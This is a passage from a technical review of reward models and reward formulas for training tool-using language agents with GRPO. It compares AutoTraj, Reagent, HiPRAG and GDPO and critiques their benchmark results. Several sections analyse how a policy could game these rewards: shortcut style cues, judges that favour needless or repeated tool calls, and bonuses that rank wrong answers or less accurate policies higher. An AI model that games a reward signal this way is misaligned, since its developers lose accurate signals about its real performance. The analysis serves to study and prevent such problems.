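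The trajectories in each pair also come from different models. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote every better trajectory and the 7-billion-parameter generator wrote every worse one, so the reward model could learn to recognise which model wrote a trajectory instead of judging its quality. In Gong and colleagues' prompts, the generator's instructions show a last line that begins "The final answer is", followed by the answer in a box, whereas the repairer's instructions allow only the box. If both models followed their instructions, and no later step standardised the text, those four words would distinguish the worse trajectory from the better one in every pair.

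Examples of AutoTraj's output after training still include the introductory words, so the policy did not consistently learn to drop them. This is weak evidence that the reward model relied on other features, since there are only three or four examples. A direct test would give the reward model pairs of trajectories by the same author, such as the generator's right and wrong attempts at the same question, but Gong and colleagues do not report one. They also never use the 5,938 high-quality originals as the better trajectory in a pair, which would have been an easy way to weaken the link between author and label.

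Some labels may contradict the formula. Suppose two correct attempts score 0.95 and 0.89. The second counts as low quality because the first is better and they do not both pass 0.9. If the repairer's rewrite of the second scores 0.87, it passes the threshold of 0.86, and the resulting pair trains the reward model to rank a trajectory scoring 0.87 above one scoring 0.89. The paper does not report how often this happened.

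It is unclear why AutoTraj needs a trained model to score trajectories. It already uses the formula to decide which trajectories are good enough, and a program can compute the formula during reinforcement learning, when the reference answer is available. The reward model is useful only if it learned something from the repairs that the formula doesn't measure, such as the value of a well-chosen search. To test this, Gong and colleagues could have compared a policy trained with the reward model's score to one trained with the formula's score, but they did not report such a comparison.

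Other pipelines avoid some of these problems. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, collected responses from five models to the same tool-use requests, scored them by comparing their calls with reference calls, and paired responses with different scores. Either response in a pair could come from any of the five models, so knowing which model wrote a response is less help in predicting its label, although stronger models presumably won more often. They chose 30,000 pairs with a balanced mix of sources and of large and small score gaps. However, each example covers a single response in a conversation, so a model trained on these pairs learns less about how the steps of a whole trajectory fit together.

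### Agent-RRM: a judge that writes before it scores

Reagent's reward model, Agent-RRM, is a copy of Qwen3-8B. It reads a trajectory and writes an analysis of the reasoning and tool use, then a short critique addressed to the agent, then a score between 0 and 1. It needs no reference answer when scoring. AutoTraj reads off a single number instead, which takes less computation than generating an analysis for every rollout.

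Fan and colleagues sampled training trajectories from eight models, ranging from 7 billion parameters to the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then wrote an analysis, critique and score for each trajectory. They first trained Agent-RRM to imitate 28,000 of these judgments, then used GRPO on another 90,000 to improve its reasoning and calibrate its scores. The paper does not give the reward used in the GRPO stage, so it is unclear how closely Agent-RRM's scores had to match the labels.

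Agent-RRM's grading instructions cover tool use in much more detail than AutoTraj's formula. The grader must look for calls to irrelevant tools, repeated calls with no new purpose, missing calls, and invented file names or results. AutoTraj's formula penalises a trajectory for containing the word "probably", while Agent-RRM's grader penalises acting on a guess without checking it. The instructions define 0 as completely incorrect or harmful reasoning and 1 as flawless reasoning with well-justified tool use. Zero is therefore less arbitrary than in AutoTraj, but the meaning of a score in between still depends on how GPT-OSS-120B grades.

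In one published example, Agent-RRM's critique helped an agent correct its answer. The task was to look up the explosive force of a catastrophe in Encyclopaedia Britannica, then name the US nuclear test with the same yield. The agent found search results about the 1908 Tunguska explosion that gave both 15 megatons and 3.5–5 megatons. It assumed 5 and chose the Cannikin test. Agent-RRM's critique was that the agent had never opened the Britannica page and so had never confirmed the yield. On its second attempt, the agent opened the page, found 15 megatons and correctly answered "Bravo".

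The other published example is less convincing, although Fan and colleagues also present it as a success. The problem is to find how many hours each of four painters worked if they worked 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks. The right answer is 189, but the agent divided by four and answered 47.25. Agent-RRM's critique identified a missing print statement in the agent's first piece of code as a flaw. It didn't mention the division, and even described the agent as already having the answer. The agent got the problem right on its second attempt, but probably because it tried again, not because of the critique.

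Researchers disagree about whether a reward model should learn from scores or from comparisons. Fan and colleagues argue that comparisons introduce biases and miss fine differences in quality. Li, Tu and colleagues first trained a model on scores, but it learned to copy the distribution of scores in the training data instead of analysing the responses. It did poorly on unfamiliar tasks, so they switched to comparisons. Li, Tu and colleagues' scores came from a fixed rule, while Agent-RRM's came with a written analysis, which may explain why scoring looked more promising to Fan and colleagues. Comparisons are also harder to use with GRPO, which needs a number for each rollout. Li, Tu and colleagues' finished model picks the better of two responses, so a developer would have to run many comparisons and convert the results into scores.

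### How accurately do reward models judge tool use?

Gong and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both judge their reward models by whether the policy improves. Neither group reports how often its model ranks held-out trajectories correctly. Results from two benchmarks that test other reward models directly suggest that judging a single tool call is much easier than judging a whole trajectory.

FC-RewardBench, which Agarwal and colleagues built at IBM, covers single calls. Each of its 1,500 items has a user request, a list of tools, a correct call and an incorrect one. The requests and correct calls come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and the incorrect calls are real mistakes made by 25 models. The most common mistakes are wrong parameter values (650 items), wrong function names (403) and the wrong number of calls (245). In one item, the only error is giving the number of players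 as 5 instead of 6.

Agarwal and colleagues tested how well models choose the correct tool call, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Six large language models, with 70 to 685 billion parameters, all scored above 80%. Eight existing reward models, trained mostly on human preferences about ordinary text, were inconsistent and generally did worse. Agarwal and colleagues' own 14-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 180,000 examples of tool use, scored highest. So for single calls, specialised training can make up for a model's much smaller size.

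Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested judgments of whole trajectories with Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 trajectory pairs. In these trajectories, an agent plans a task, recovers from tool errors, refuses an unsafe request, or handles a request that no available tool can help with. About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by various models, and the rest have deliberate faults, such as a swapped constraint or a repeated failed call.

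The benchmark's design guards against the style cues that AutoTraj's pairs allow. Some of the worse trajectories are copies of good ones with a small edit to the agent's text and the same tool calls and results. The researchers also kept lengths similar. In the hard single-request planning tasks, for example, the better trajectories average 4,340 tokens and the worse ones 4,355. A panel of language models labeled the pairs, and two people independently checked 291 of them. The two checkers agreed substantially, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.71 to 0.86.

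Wang and colleagues tested 21 evaluators: six reward models that return a number, three that write a critique and choose, and twelve general language models. The averages below give each evaluator equal weight.

| Type of task | Pairs | Average accuracy | Best evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, single request, easy | 144 | 74.7% | 84.6% |
| Planning, single request, hard | 158 | 67.7% | 74.8% |
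| Planning, several requests, easy | 109 | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| Recovering from tool errors | 361 | 66.1% | 75.4% |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 62.7% | 84.8% |
| No suitable tool | 275 | 62.0% | 75.6% |
| Planning, several requests, hard | 73 | 58.8% | 68.8% |

The general model Qwen-Plus had the best overall score, 69.96%. Eight other evaluators came within 1.5 points of it, too close to rank them given the number of pairs. The hardest category was planning over several requests with complicated constraints, where the user often changes a requirement partway through. Weak judges tended to reward an agent for carrying out the original plan, even though the user no longer wanted it.

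The evaluators' accuracy varied most on safety refusals. GPT-5 got 84.8% right, while the reward models that return a number scored between 49% and 59%, close to chance. GPT-5's lead may be partly due to how the pairs were labelled, since its successor GPT-5.1 was one of the models that supplied the labels. The category also has only 51 pairs. The strongest models in the test date from 2025, so newer ones may judge better.

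AutoTraj's reward model is most similar to the four tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that return a number. These averaged between 61.7% and 67.0%. None had specialised training on tool-use trajectories, so AutoTraj's model may do better on the kinds of task it learned from. A 70-billion-parameter model of the same type reached 69.2%, but one with 27 billion scored only 52.8%, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score individual steps of tool use, likewise found that larger models do better but that size is not enough without specialised training.

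Accuracy also depends on the length of the trajectory. For trajectories with more than 30 turns, the judges that write and choose averaged 65.8%, and the reward models that return a number averaged 52.0%. When length is measured in tokens, however, the general language models did worst on the longest inputs. Several scored below 50% on inputs over 32,000 tokens, probably because they have to read both trajectories at once. That result must come from few pairs, since the longest single trajectory has about 30,000 tokens and typical ones have between 1,000 and 7,000. AutoTraj's training attempts had at most three tool calls, so length is less of a problem for its reward model than for Reagent's, which scores attempts of up to 13 steps.

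Two of the common errors matter for training models to use tools. When no tool was needed, judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary calls over one that simply answered. Wang and colleagues call this "effort bias". After a tool error, judges often gave credit for any retry, even one that repeated the failed call exactly. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to make unnecessary calls and to repeat failed ones.

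An imperfect judge can still be useful for choosing between attempts. Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt each task in the Berkeley leaderboard four times, then had different judges each pick one attempt per task. Picking at random gave a score of 49.3, and picking a successful attempt whenever one existed would have given 61.5. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1, about 48% of the possible gain over random picking. Skywork-Reward-V2, a much smaller reward model that returns a number, reached 52.1, or about 23%. The attempts in this test were fixed in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing in response to the judge's scores, including the mistaken ones.

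## How are the three rewards combined into one number?

GRPO needs a single reward for each rollout, so developers have to combine the format, outcome and trajectory rewards into one number. They mainly have to decide whether a rollout with a wrong answer can receive any trajectory reward. AutoTraj gives this reward only when the answer is at least partly right, which is called gating, while Reagent gives it regardless of the answer. The two approaches give similar results in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, but they differ sharply when every rollout in a group fails.

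### Three reward formulas

In AutoTraj, a rollout must have a valid format and an answer that earns some credit before its trajectory score counts. If $f$ is the token-level F1 of the answer and $s$ is the reward model's score, the total reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the format is valid and } f = 0 \\ \min\big(3,\ f + 0.2\,\max(s, 0)\big) & \text{if the format is valid and } f > 0 \end{cases}$$

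Gong and colleagues count negative reward model scores as 0, multiply positive ones by 0.2 and cap the total reward at 3. A fully correct answer reaches the cap only at a score of 10, so the cap rarely matters unless scores are very high. A malformed rollout gets −1 even if it contains the right answer.

Reagent uses a plain sum:

$$R = c + 0.3\,s$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is Agent-RRM's score, between 0 and 1. The formula has no separate format reward. Fan and colleagues include the score whether the answer is right or wrong because they want to reward sound reasoning and penalise poor reasoning in every rollout.

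Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, train search agents with a gated reward:

$$R = 0.8\,A + 0.2\,F + 0.4\,A\,F\,\frac{n_{\text{good}}}{n}$$

$A$ is 1 if the answer is right, $F$ is 1 if the format is right, and $n_{\text{good}}/n$ is the share of steps that were good decisions. The last term is zero unless both the answer and the format are right. The step judgments come from prompted language models, not from a trained trajectory reward model. A search counts as unnecessary if the policy produces an equivalent answer to the same query without the search tool. A step without a search counts as faulty if a checking model finds an error in it.

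HiPRAG penalizes format failures much less than AutoTraj does. A malformed rollout with the right answer still earns 0.8. When Wu and colleagues raised the format weight from 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6, accuracy fell. A likely reason is that a well-formed wrong answer earns the whole format weight. Raising that weight from 0.2 to 0.6 shrinks the reward gap between a well-formed wrong answer and a well-formed right answer with no process bonus from 0.8 to 0.4.

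### One group under each formula

Suppose the policy attempts a question four times. One rollout has a bad format, no usable answer and an assumed trajectory score of 0. Another is well formed but wrong, with a trajectory score of 0.9. The other two are fully correct, with scores of 0.2 and 0.9. The table shows each rollout's reward under the three formulas, with its GRPO advantage in brackets. Each rollout has the same trajectory score in all three formulas, although the scales of these scores differ in practice.

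| Rollout | AutoTraj | Reagent | HiPRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad format | −1 (−1.48) | 0 (−1.23) | 0 (−1.15) |
| Wrong answer, score 0.9 | 0 (−0.35) | 0.27 (−0.72) | 0.20 (−0.80) |
| Right answer, score 0.2 | 1.04 (0.83) | 1.06 (0.78) | 1.08 (0.73) |
| Right answer, score 0.9 | 1.18 (0.99) | 1.27 (1.17) | 1.36 (1.22) |

With an outcome reward alone, both right answers would have an advantage of 1 and both failures −1. All three formulas separate the two right answers, with a gap of 0.16 for AutoTraj, 0.40 for Reagent and 0.49 for HiPRAG. AutoTraj's gap is the smallest because it has the smallest weight and because its −1 for bad format increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. If the malformed rollout had been well formed and wrong, AutoTraj's gap would have been 0.25.

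The format penalty on the malformed rollout also lowers the average reward, so the wrong answer's advantage in AutoTraj is only −0.35. If the malformed rollout had been well formed but wrong, both wrong answers would have had an advantage of −1.00. A format failure in one rollout therefore weakens the training signal for both trajectory quality and correctness.

*HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the rewards instead, so $R = c \times s$. Its agents answer questions about large images by zooming in on parts of them. A language model scores each search from 0 to 1, using a record of how a person searched the same image. In the example above, the rewards would be 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.9, and the right answer with the lower score would have an advantage of −0.20. Training would make that rollout less likely, even though it is one of only two that reach the right answer.

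Even so, models trained with Chen and colleagues' method were more accurate than models trained on the final answer alone in all 24 comparisons, across four models and six benchmarks. That is evidence for using a process score, but it doesn't show that multiplying works better than adding a gated bonus.

### When every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds

Now suppose all four rollouts are well formed but wrong, with trajectory scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. AutoTraj gives each 0 and HiPRAG gives each 0.2, so neither provides a learning signal. Reagent gives them 0.03, 0.09, 0.15 and 0.27, which become advantages of −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52.

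If all four trajectories are right and have the same scores as before, every formula ranks them by score. AutoTraj's rewards are 1.02, 1.06, 1.10 and 1.18, and HiPRAG's are 1.04, 1.12, 1.20 and 1.36. The advantages are again −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52 under all three formulas.

This limits how much AutoTraj's trajectory reward can help with sparse rewards, which were one of Gong and colleagues' main reasons for adding it. The trajectory reward creates a signal only in groups where every rollout earns the same positive F1. Groups with both right and wrong answers already had a signal from the outcome reward. Groups where every answer has an F1 of 0 still have none, so the trajectory reward doesn't help with questions the policy cannot yet answer, which are usually the more serious problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method.

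Reagent's approach can help on these questions if the judge scores the closest failures highest. A rollout that finds Vienna and then names the wrong river should score higher than one that never searches. However, Agent-RRM has no reference answer, so it might give its highest score to a wrong answer with tidy reasoning. GRPO would then reinforce that rollout with an advantage of 1.52, the same as the best right answer in the all-correct group. The best evaluator on Plan-RewardBench picked the better of two trajectories only 70% of the time, so such mistakes could be common.

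Reagent can also reinforce a wrong answer in a group that also contains a right one. For example, a group of eight rollouts might contain a right answer with a score of 0.9, a wrong one with 0.9, and six wrong ones with 0.2 each. Their rewards would be 1.27, 0.27 and six of 0.06, with an average of 0.24. The wrong answer with a reward of 0.27 is above average, so it has a small positive advantage of 0.08.

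Whether developers should gate therefore depends on how well the judge ranks failures. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues trained policies both with and without gating using the same reward model, so their results can't show which is better.

### Why a small weight can have a large effect

The all-correct group has identical advantages under all three formulas because the weight on the trajectory score cancels. Suppose every rollout in an AutoTraj group has the same F1, $f$, every trajectory score is positive and no reward reaches the cap. With a weight of $\alpha$, the rewards are

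$$R_i = f + \alpha s_i$$

Their mean is $f + \alpha \bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average score, so each reward differs from the mean by $\alpha(s_i - \bar{s})$. Their standard deviation is $\alpha\sigma_s$, where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The advantage is then

$$A_i = \frac{\alpha\,(s_i - \bar{s})}{\alpha\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

A weight of 0.002 gives the same advantages as a weight of 0.2. The only exception is a weight so small that the constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero becomes significant. AutoTraj replaces negative scores with 0 before weighting, so the weight still cancels unless every score is 0 or below.

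The weight matters when the answers in a group differ in quality, because it determines how much the trajectory score counts relative to the answer. In an all-correct group, the trajectory score provides the entire signal at full strength, even if a developer chose a low weight to make it a gentle tie-breaker. Some correct answers must fall below the group's average, and training makes those less likely. The lowest-scoring one in the example has an advantage of −1.18, which is worse than the −1 that a wrong answer receives under an outcome reward in an evenly split group.

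Such groups become more common as the policy improves. *PAPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a right-or-wrong reward and found that the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. That share includes rollouts from all-wrong groups, but a gated trajectory score would distinguish between rollouts only in the all-correct ones.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also magnifies small differences between scores, which may be meaningless. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, although the differences in the second are a tenth as large and could easily be noise in the judge. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes the same effect when a model chooses between attempting an answer and declining.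 Even if the two choices earn almost the same reward, the division produces a large push towards one of them.

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) added a bonus of only 0.1 for right answers that used an image-cropping tool, and the model called the tool substantially more often. The cancellation probably contributed. If four rollouts are all right and only one uses the tool, that rollout gets the same advantage as if it had been the only right answer.

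The effect can destabilise training, though it usually doesn't seem to. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend lists of items, with a reward based on how many people had named each item. If only one list in a group contained an item named by one person out of 40, that list received the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One run diverged after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a control on list length, trained normally. The paper describes the amplification as a worst case.

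PPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the weight keeps its effect in HiPRAG, which used PPO to compare weights for the process bonus. Average accuracy was 59.3% with no bonus, 59.6% with a weight of 0.2, 64.1% with 0.4 and 62.5% with 0.6. Wu and colleagues suggest that at 0.6, reward differences between right answers dominated training and encouraged short, cautious plans without corrective steps. Under GRPO, these differences dominate an all-correct group at any weight, which may be one reason why Reagent did about equally well with weights from 0.2 to 0.4.

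The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the key difference between GRPO and its variant Dr. GRPO, which omits it. Without the division, the advantages in the all-correct AutoTraj group would be −0.07, −0.03, 0.01 and 0.09, while an outcome reward in an evenly split group would still give ±0.5. The trajectory score would again have the minor influence its weight suggests. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* uses this approach and multiplies all the advantages by a fixed factor of 6.

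### AutoTraj's gate does not always put correctness first

The gate lets the trajectory reward through for any F1 above zero, although Gong and colleagues say it limits that reward to correct predictions so that faulty reasoning is not reinforced. Suppose the reference answer is "Danube River". The wrong answer "the Rhine River" shares one word with it and has an F1 of 0.4. If its trajectory scores 5, its total reward is 0.4 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4. A rollout with the right answer, an F1 of 1 and a trajectory score of 1 gets 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, so GRPO would favour the wrong answer.

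With a weight of 0.2, a worse answer gets a higher combined reward than a better one if its trajectory score is higher by more than five times the gap in F1. In this example, the F1 gap is 0.6, so a lead of more than 3 points is enough. Under the reward model's pairwise loss, a 3-point lead corresponds to a predicted probability of 95% that the higher-scoring trajectory is better. The loss also pushes the scores of easy pairs further apart and sets no upper limit on the scores.

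This is a risk when answers have several words, but not when the F1 is always 0 or 1, as with mathematics problems whose answer is a single number.

Reagent has no gate, but a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. Its bonus is at most 0.3, so a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.3. Right answers also always earn more in HiPRAG, where they get at least 0.8 and wrong ones get at most 0.2. If developers want correctness to come first, limiting the size of the trajectory reward matters more than gating it.

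They can also make the bonus proportional to the quality of the answer. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) multiplies the F1 by $1 + \alpha$ for tool calls that reduce the model's uncertainty, and leaves it unchanged for other calls. If AutoTraj used $f(1 + 0.2s)$, the wrong answer in the Danube example would earn 0.8 and the right one 1.2. A high enough score could still reverse the order, so the bonus works best with a limit. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds 0.5% of the answer reward for each tool call, up to 15% in total. A response whose answer reward is more than 15% higher than another's therefore always gets the higher total, before any penalties for bad formatting or repetition.

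### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue against adding up the rewards before normalising them. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two rollouts. If the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases (Liu and colleagues divide by $G-1$ in the standard deviation), so earning both rewards counts for no more than earning one.

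Their alternative is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). It computes a separate advantage for each reward, then adds the advantages together:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for rollout $i$, and $w_k$ is its weight. When one of two rollouts earns no reward, the other has an advantage of 0.71 if it earns one reward and 1.41 if it earns both. GDPO then normalises these sums across the whole batch of questions, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

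In another example, Liu and colleagues are wrong to say that GDPO would give a signal where GRPO gives none. Three rollouts earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward, and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. GDPO's separate advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second. With equal weights, they add up to zero for every rollout.

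*BalCapRL* (2026) points out more generally that summing the rewards first erases the difference between any two combinations with the same total. In AutoTraj, for instance, an F1 of 0.8 with a trajectory score of 2 earns 1.2, as does an F1 of 1 with a score of 1. This can be acceptable if the weights reflect how much the developers value each reward, because the developers should then be indifferent between two rollouts with the same total.

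GDPO's main advantage for trajectory rewards is that the weight no longer cancels, because GDPO applies it after the division. In the all-correct group, the outcome reward contributes nothing, and the trajectory reward, with a weight of 0.2, contributes −0.24, −0.10, 0.03 and 0.30. By comparison, an outcome reward in an evenly split group contributes ±1. The final normalisation divides everything in the batch by the same number, so these proportions stay the same. However, GDPO still inflates tiny differences between scores before it applies the weight, so it reduces the influence of a noisy judge but does not remove it. Neither AutoTraj nor Reagent uses GDPO.

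Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling with the format and correctness rewards from *ToolRL*. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question, and evaluated them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. They averaged the trained models' results over five runs.

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
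| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO improved accuracy by 2.6 points on the smaller model and 1.7 on the larger one. Simply removing the division from GRPO is risky, because the model trained that way never learned the format. This is possibly because the format reward ranges only from 0 to 1, while the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3. With the division, a group whose correctness rewards are all equal gives full-sized advantages for format. This effect makes a small trajectory weight misleading, but it may have helped the model learn the format.

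Results from other groups are mixed. In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) report that GDPO was about 2% more accurate than GRPO on average for questions about images. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on coding with models of four sizes. The methods' average scores differed by at most 0.2 points for the three smaller models, and GDPO scored 1.6 points higher for the largest.

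Hu and colleagues propose a different change, which affects only GRPO's denominator. The denominator depends on the variance of the summed reward, which equals the sum of all the rewards' variances and covariances, so a reward with a large range can dominate it. Their method replaces these terms with correlations, which don't depend on the range. If the trajectory reward is the only one that varies, its correlation with itself is 1, so the method divides by 1. In the all-correct group, the advantages would be −0.07, −0.03, 0.01 and 0.09, the same as without any division. This preserves both the weight and the size of the differences between scores. In coding, the method beat GRPO and GDPO on average at all four model sizes. It also beat GRPO by about 2.7 points on tool calling with two of the models.

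Other objections apply to separate normalisation in general. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, and that updates for conflicting goals can still interfere with each other. In the training logs in *What Broke & Why*, four GDPO variants all failed to beat a baseline that summed the rewards and counted the extra ones only when the response was correct. *What Broke & Why* attributes the first variant's failure to normalising each of its five rewards separately, which it says diluted the signal from correctness. But another variant ran out of memory and one was unstable, so the logs are weak evidence against GDPO itself.

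Gating can be combined with separate normalisation, as Liu and colleagues did when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They used one reward for a right answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit on AIME. Giving the length reward only for right answers had a much larger effect. Under GRPO, the share of AIME responses over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, while average accuracy across five benchmarks stayed at 68.3%. Under GDPO, the share rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, and average accuracy improved from 68.9% to 70.3%.

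This suggests that gating helps more when developers also normalise the rewards separately. However, a policy can easily meet a length limit without solving anything. The results apply to trajectory rewards only to the extent that the policy can raise its trajectory score as easily, for example by leaving out the word "probably".

### Can a trajectory reward change which policy is best?

Researchers studied the effects of extra rewards long before language models. In one case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal earned a bonus for moving towards it, and learned to ride in loops that collected the bonus repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which bonuses avoid such problems in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999).

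Their answer is potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives every situation a value. When the agent moves from situation $x$ to situation $x'$, it earns a bonus of

$$\gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 1, the intermediate values cancel, and the bonuses over a whole trajectory add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. All rollouts for a question start from the same place. If the potential is also 0 at the end of every trajectory, they all receive the same total bonus, so the best policy stays the same. The cyclist would lose as much by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding towards it.

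For the Meitner question, a designer could set the potential to 1 once the policy has found Vienna, and to 0 before that and after the final answer. A rollout that finds Vienna gets a reward of +1 at that step and −1 when it finishes, while one that never finds it gets 0 throughout. These rewards total 0 in both cases, but an algorithm that uses the reward at each step learns sooner that finding Vienna was progress.

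Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. A trajectory reward for a finished rollout is not potential-based in this sense, because it gives different totals to rollouts that started from the same question.

Both AutoTraj's and Reagent's formulas can give a less accurate policy the higher total reward. Suppose one policy double-checks its results and is right 80% of the time, but its trajectories score only 0.3 because they contain words such as "recheck". Another policy skips the checks and is right 75% of the time, and its trajectories score 0.9. If answers are either fully right or fully wrong, AutoTraj's formula gives the first policy an average reward of 0.8 × 1.06 = 0.85 and the second 0.75 × 1.18 = 0.89. Reagent's formula gives them 0.80 + 0.09 = 0.89 and 0.75 + 0.27 = 1.02.

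Gating makes this less severe. The policy that skips the checks stays ahead until its accuracy falls to 71.9% in AutoTraj and 62% in Reagent. Part of the difference comes from Reagent's higher weight of 0.3, since a gated bonus with that weight would put the limit at 68.7%. The conflict disappears if the most accurate policy also has the highest trajectory scores, so the quality of the reward model also matters.

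Making AutoTraj's or Reagent's trajectory reward potential-based would not avoid the problem. Both methods use GRPO with only the total reward of each rollout, from which it subtracts the group's average. A potential-based bonus would add the same amount to every rollout for a question, so the subtraction would remove it. To affect training, the trajectory reward has to favour some finished rollouts over others, which means losing Ng and colleagues' guarantee.

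## Does adding a trajectory reward make the model more accurate?

In both central experiments, the model trained with a trajectory reward was more accurate on average than the model trained without one, by 4.1 points for AutoTraj and 3.6 points for Reagent. However, most of AutoTraj's gain comes from ten competition problems, and neither group reports repeating its training runs. Newer studies suggest that other changes to training, such as sampling more rollouts or repairing the search engine's document collection, can matter more than a denser reward.

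### AutoTraj on nine benchmarks

Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, to use a Wikipedia search engine and a Python interpreter. They tested it on nine benchmarks. AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 are school mathematics competitions, MATH is a larger set of competition problems, and GSM8K has simpler word problems. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has expert-level questions in many subjects.

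The most informative comparison is with a control model trained on the same data but with only the format and outcome rewards. The table also includes Tool-Star, the earlier method from which AutoTraj took its questions. Tool-Star used the same data for reinforcement learning, but its cold start used 54,000 trajectories, about four times as many as AutoTraj's.

| Benchmark | Control | AutoTraj | Gain over control | Tool-Star |
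|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.33 | 23.33 | 20.00 | 16.67 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.33 | 10.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| AMC 2023 | 42.50 | 47.50 | 5.00 | 45.00 |
| GSM8K | 78.85 | 79.98 | 1.13 | 79.91 |
| MATH | 69.00 | 69.10 | 0.10 | 69.50 |
| HotpotQA | 28.00 | 28.50 | 0.50 | 27.00 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28.50 | 29.50 | 1.00 | 29.50 |
| MuSiQue | 14.00 | 14.50 | 0.50 | 9.00 |
| HLE | 5.20 | 7.00 | 1.80 | 4.60 |
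| Average | 30.30 | 34.38 | 4.08 | 31.98 |

AutoTraj beat the control on every benchmark, but the three competitions account for about 3.5 points of the 4.1-point average gain. The competitions have only 100 problems in total, of which AutoTraj solved 29 and the control solved 19. The average gives every benchmark equal weight, so one of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 counts as much as 44 of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K. On the other six benchmarks, the average gain was 0.8 points.

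Some of those smaller gains may amount to one or two questions. Every published score on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be if the researchers had marked 200 questions per benchmark right or wrong. In that case, AutoTraj answered one more question correctly than the control on HotpotQA, two more on 2WikiMultiHopQA and one more on MuSiQue. The paper describes the scores as F1 scores, but those would rarely all be multiples of 0.5.

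A gap of ten problems out of 100 could be due to chance. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about six problems. The gap would then be 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of two. Both models attempted the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem might give a clearer answer, but Gong and colleagues do not publish that comparison. They also report no error bars or repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would change if they trained both models again.

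More than half of the gain comes from AIME 2024. AutoTraj solved seven of its problems and the control solved one, fewer than the two that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved before any training. ToRL, an earlier method that trains a model to run code but uses neither a cold start nor a trajectory reward, also solved seven. But ToRL solved only one problem on AIME 2025, a test of similar difficulty, so scores on such small tests are a poor guide to a model's ability.

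The largest gain was on the hardest mathematics, which is also surprising. AutoTraj's trajectory reward adds nothing when every rollout in a group fails, and such groups should be common on problems as hard as AIME's. The reward could still help indirectly if what the policy learns on easier problems carries over to harder ones, but Gong and colleagues do not test this.

### What AutoTraj's ablations show

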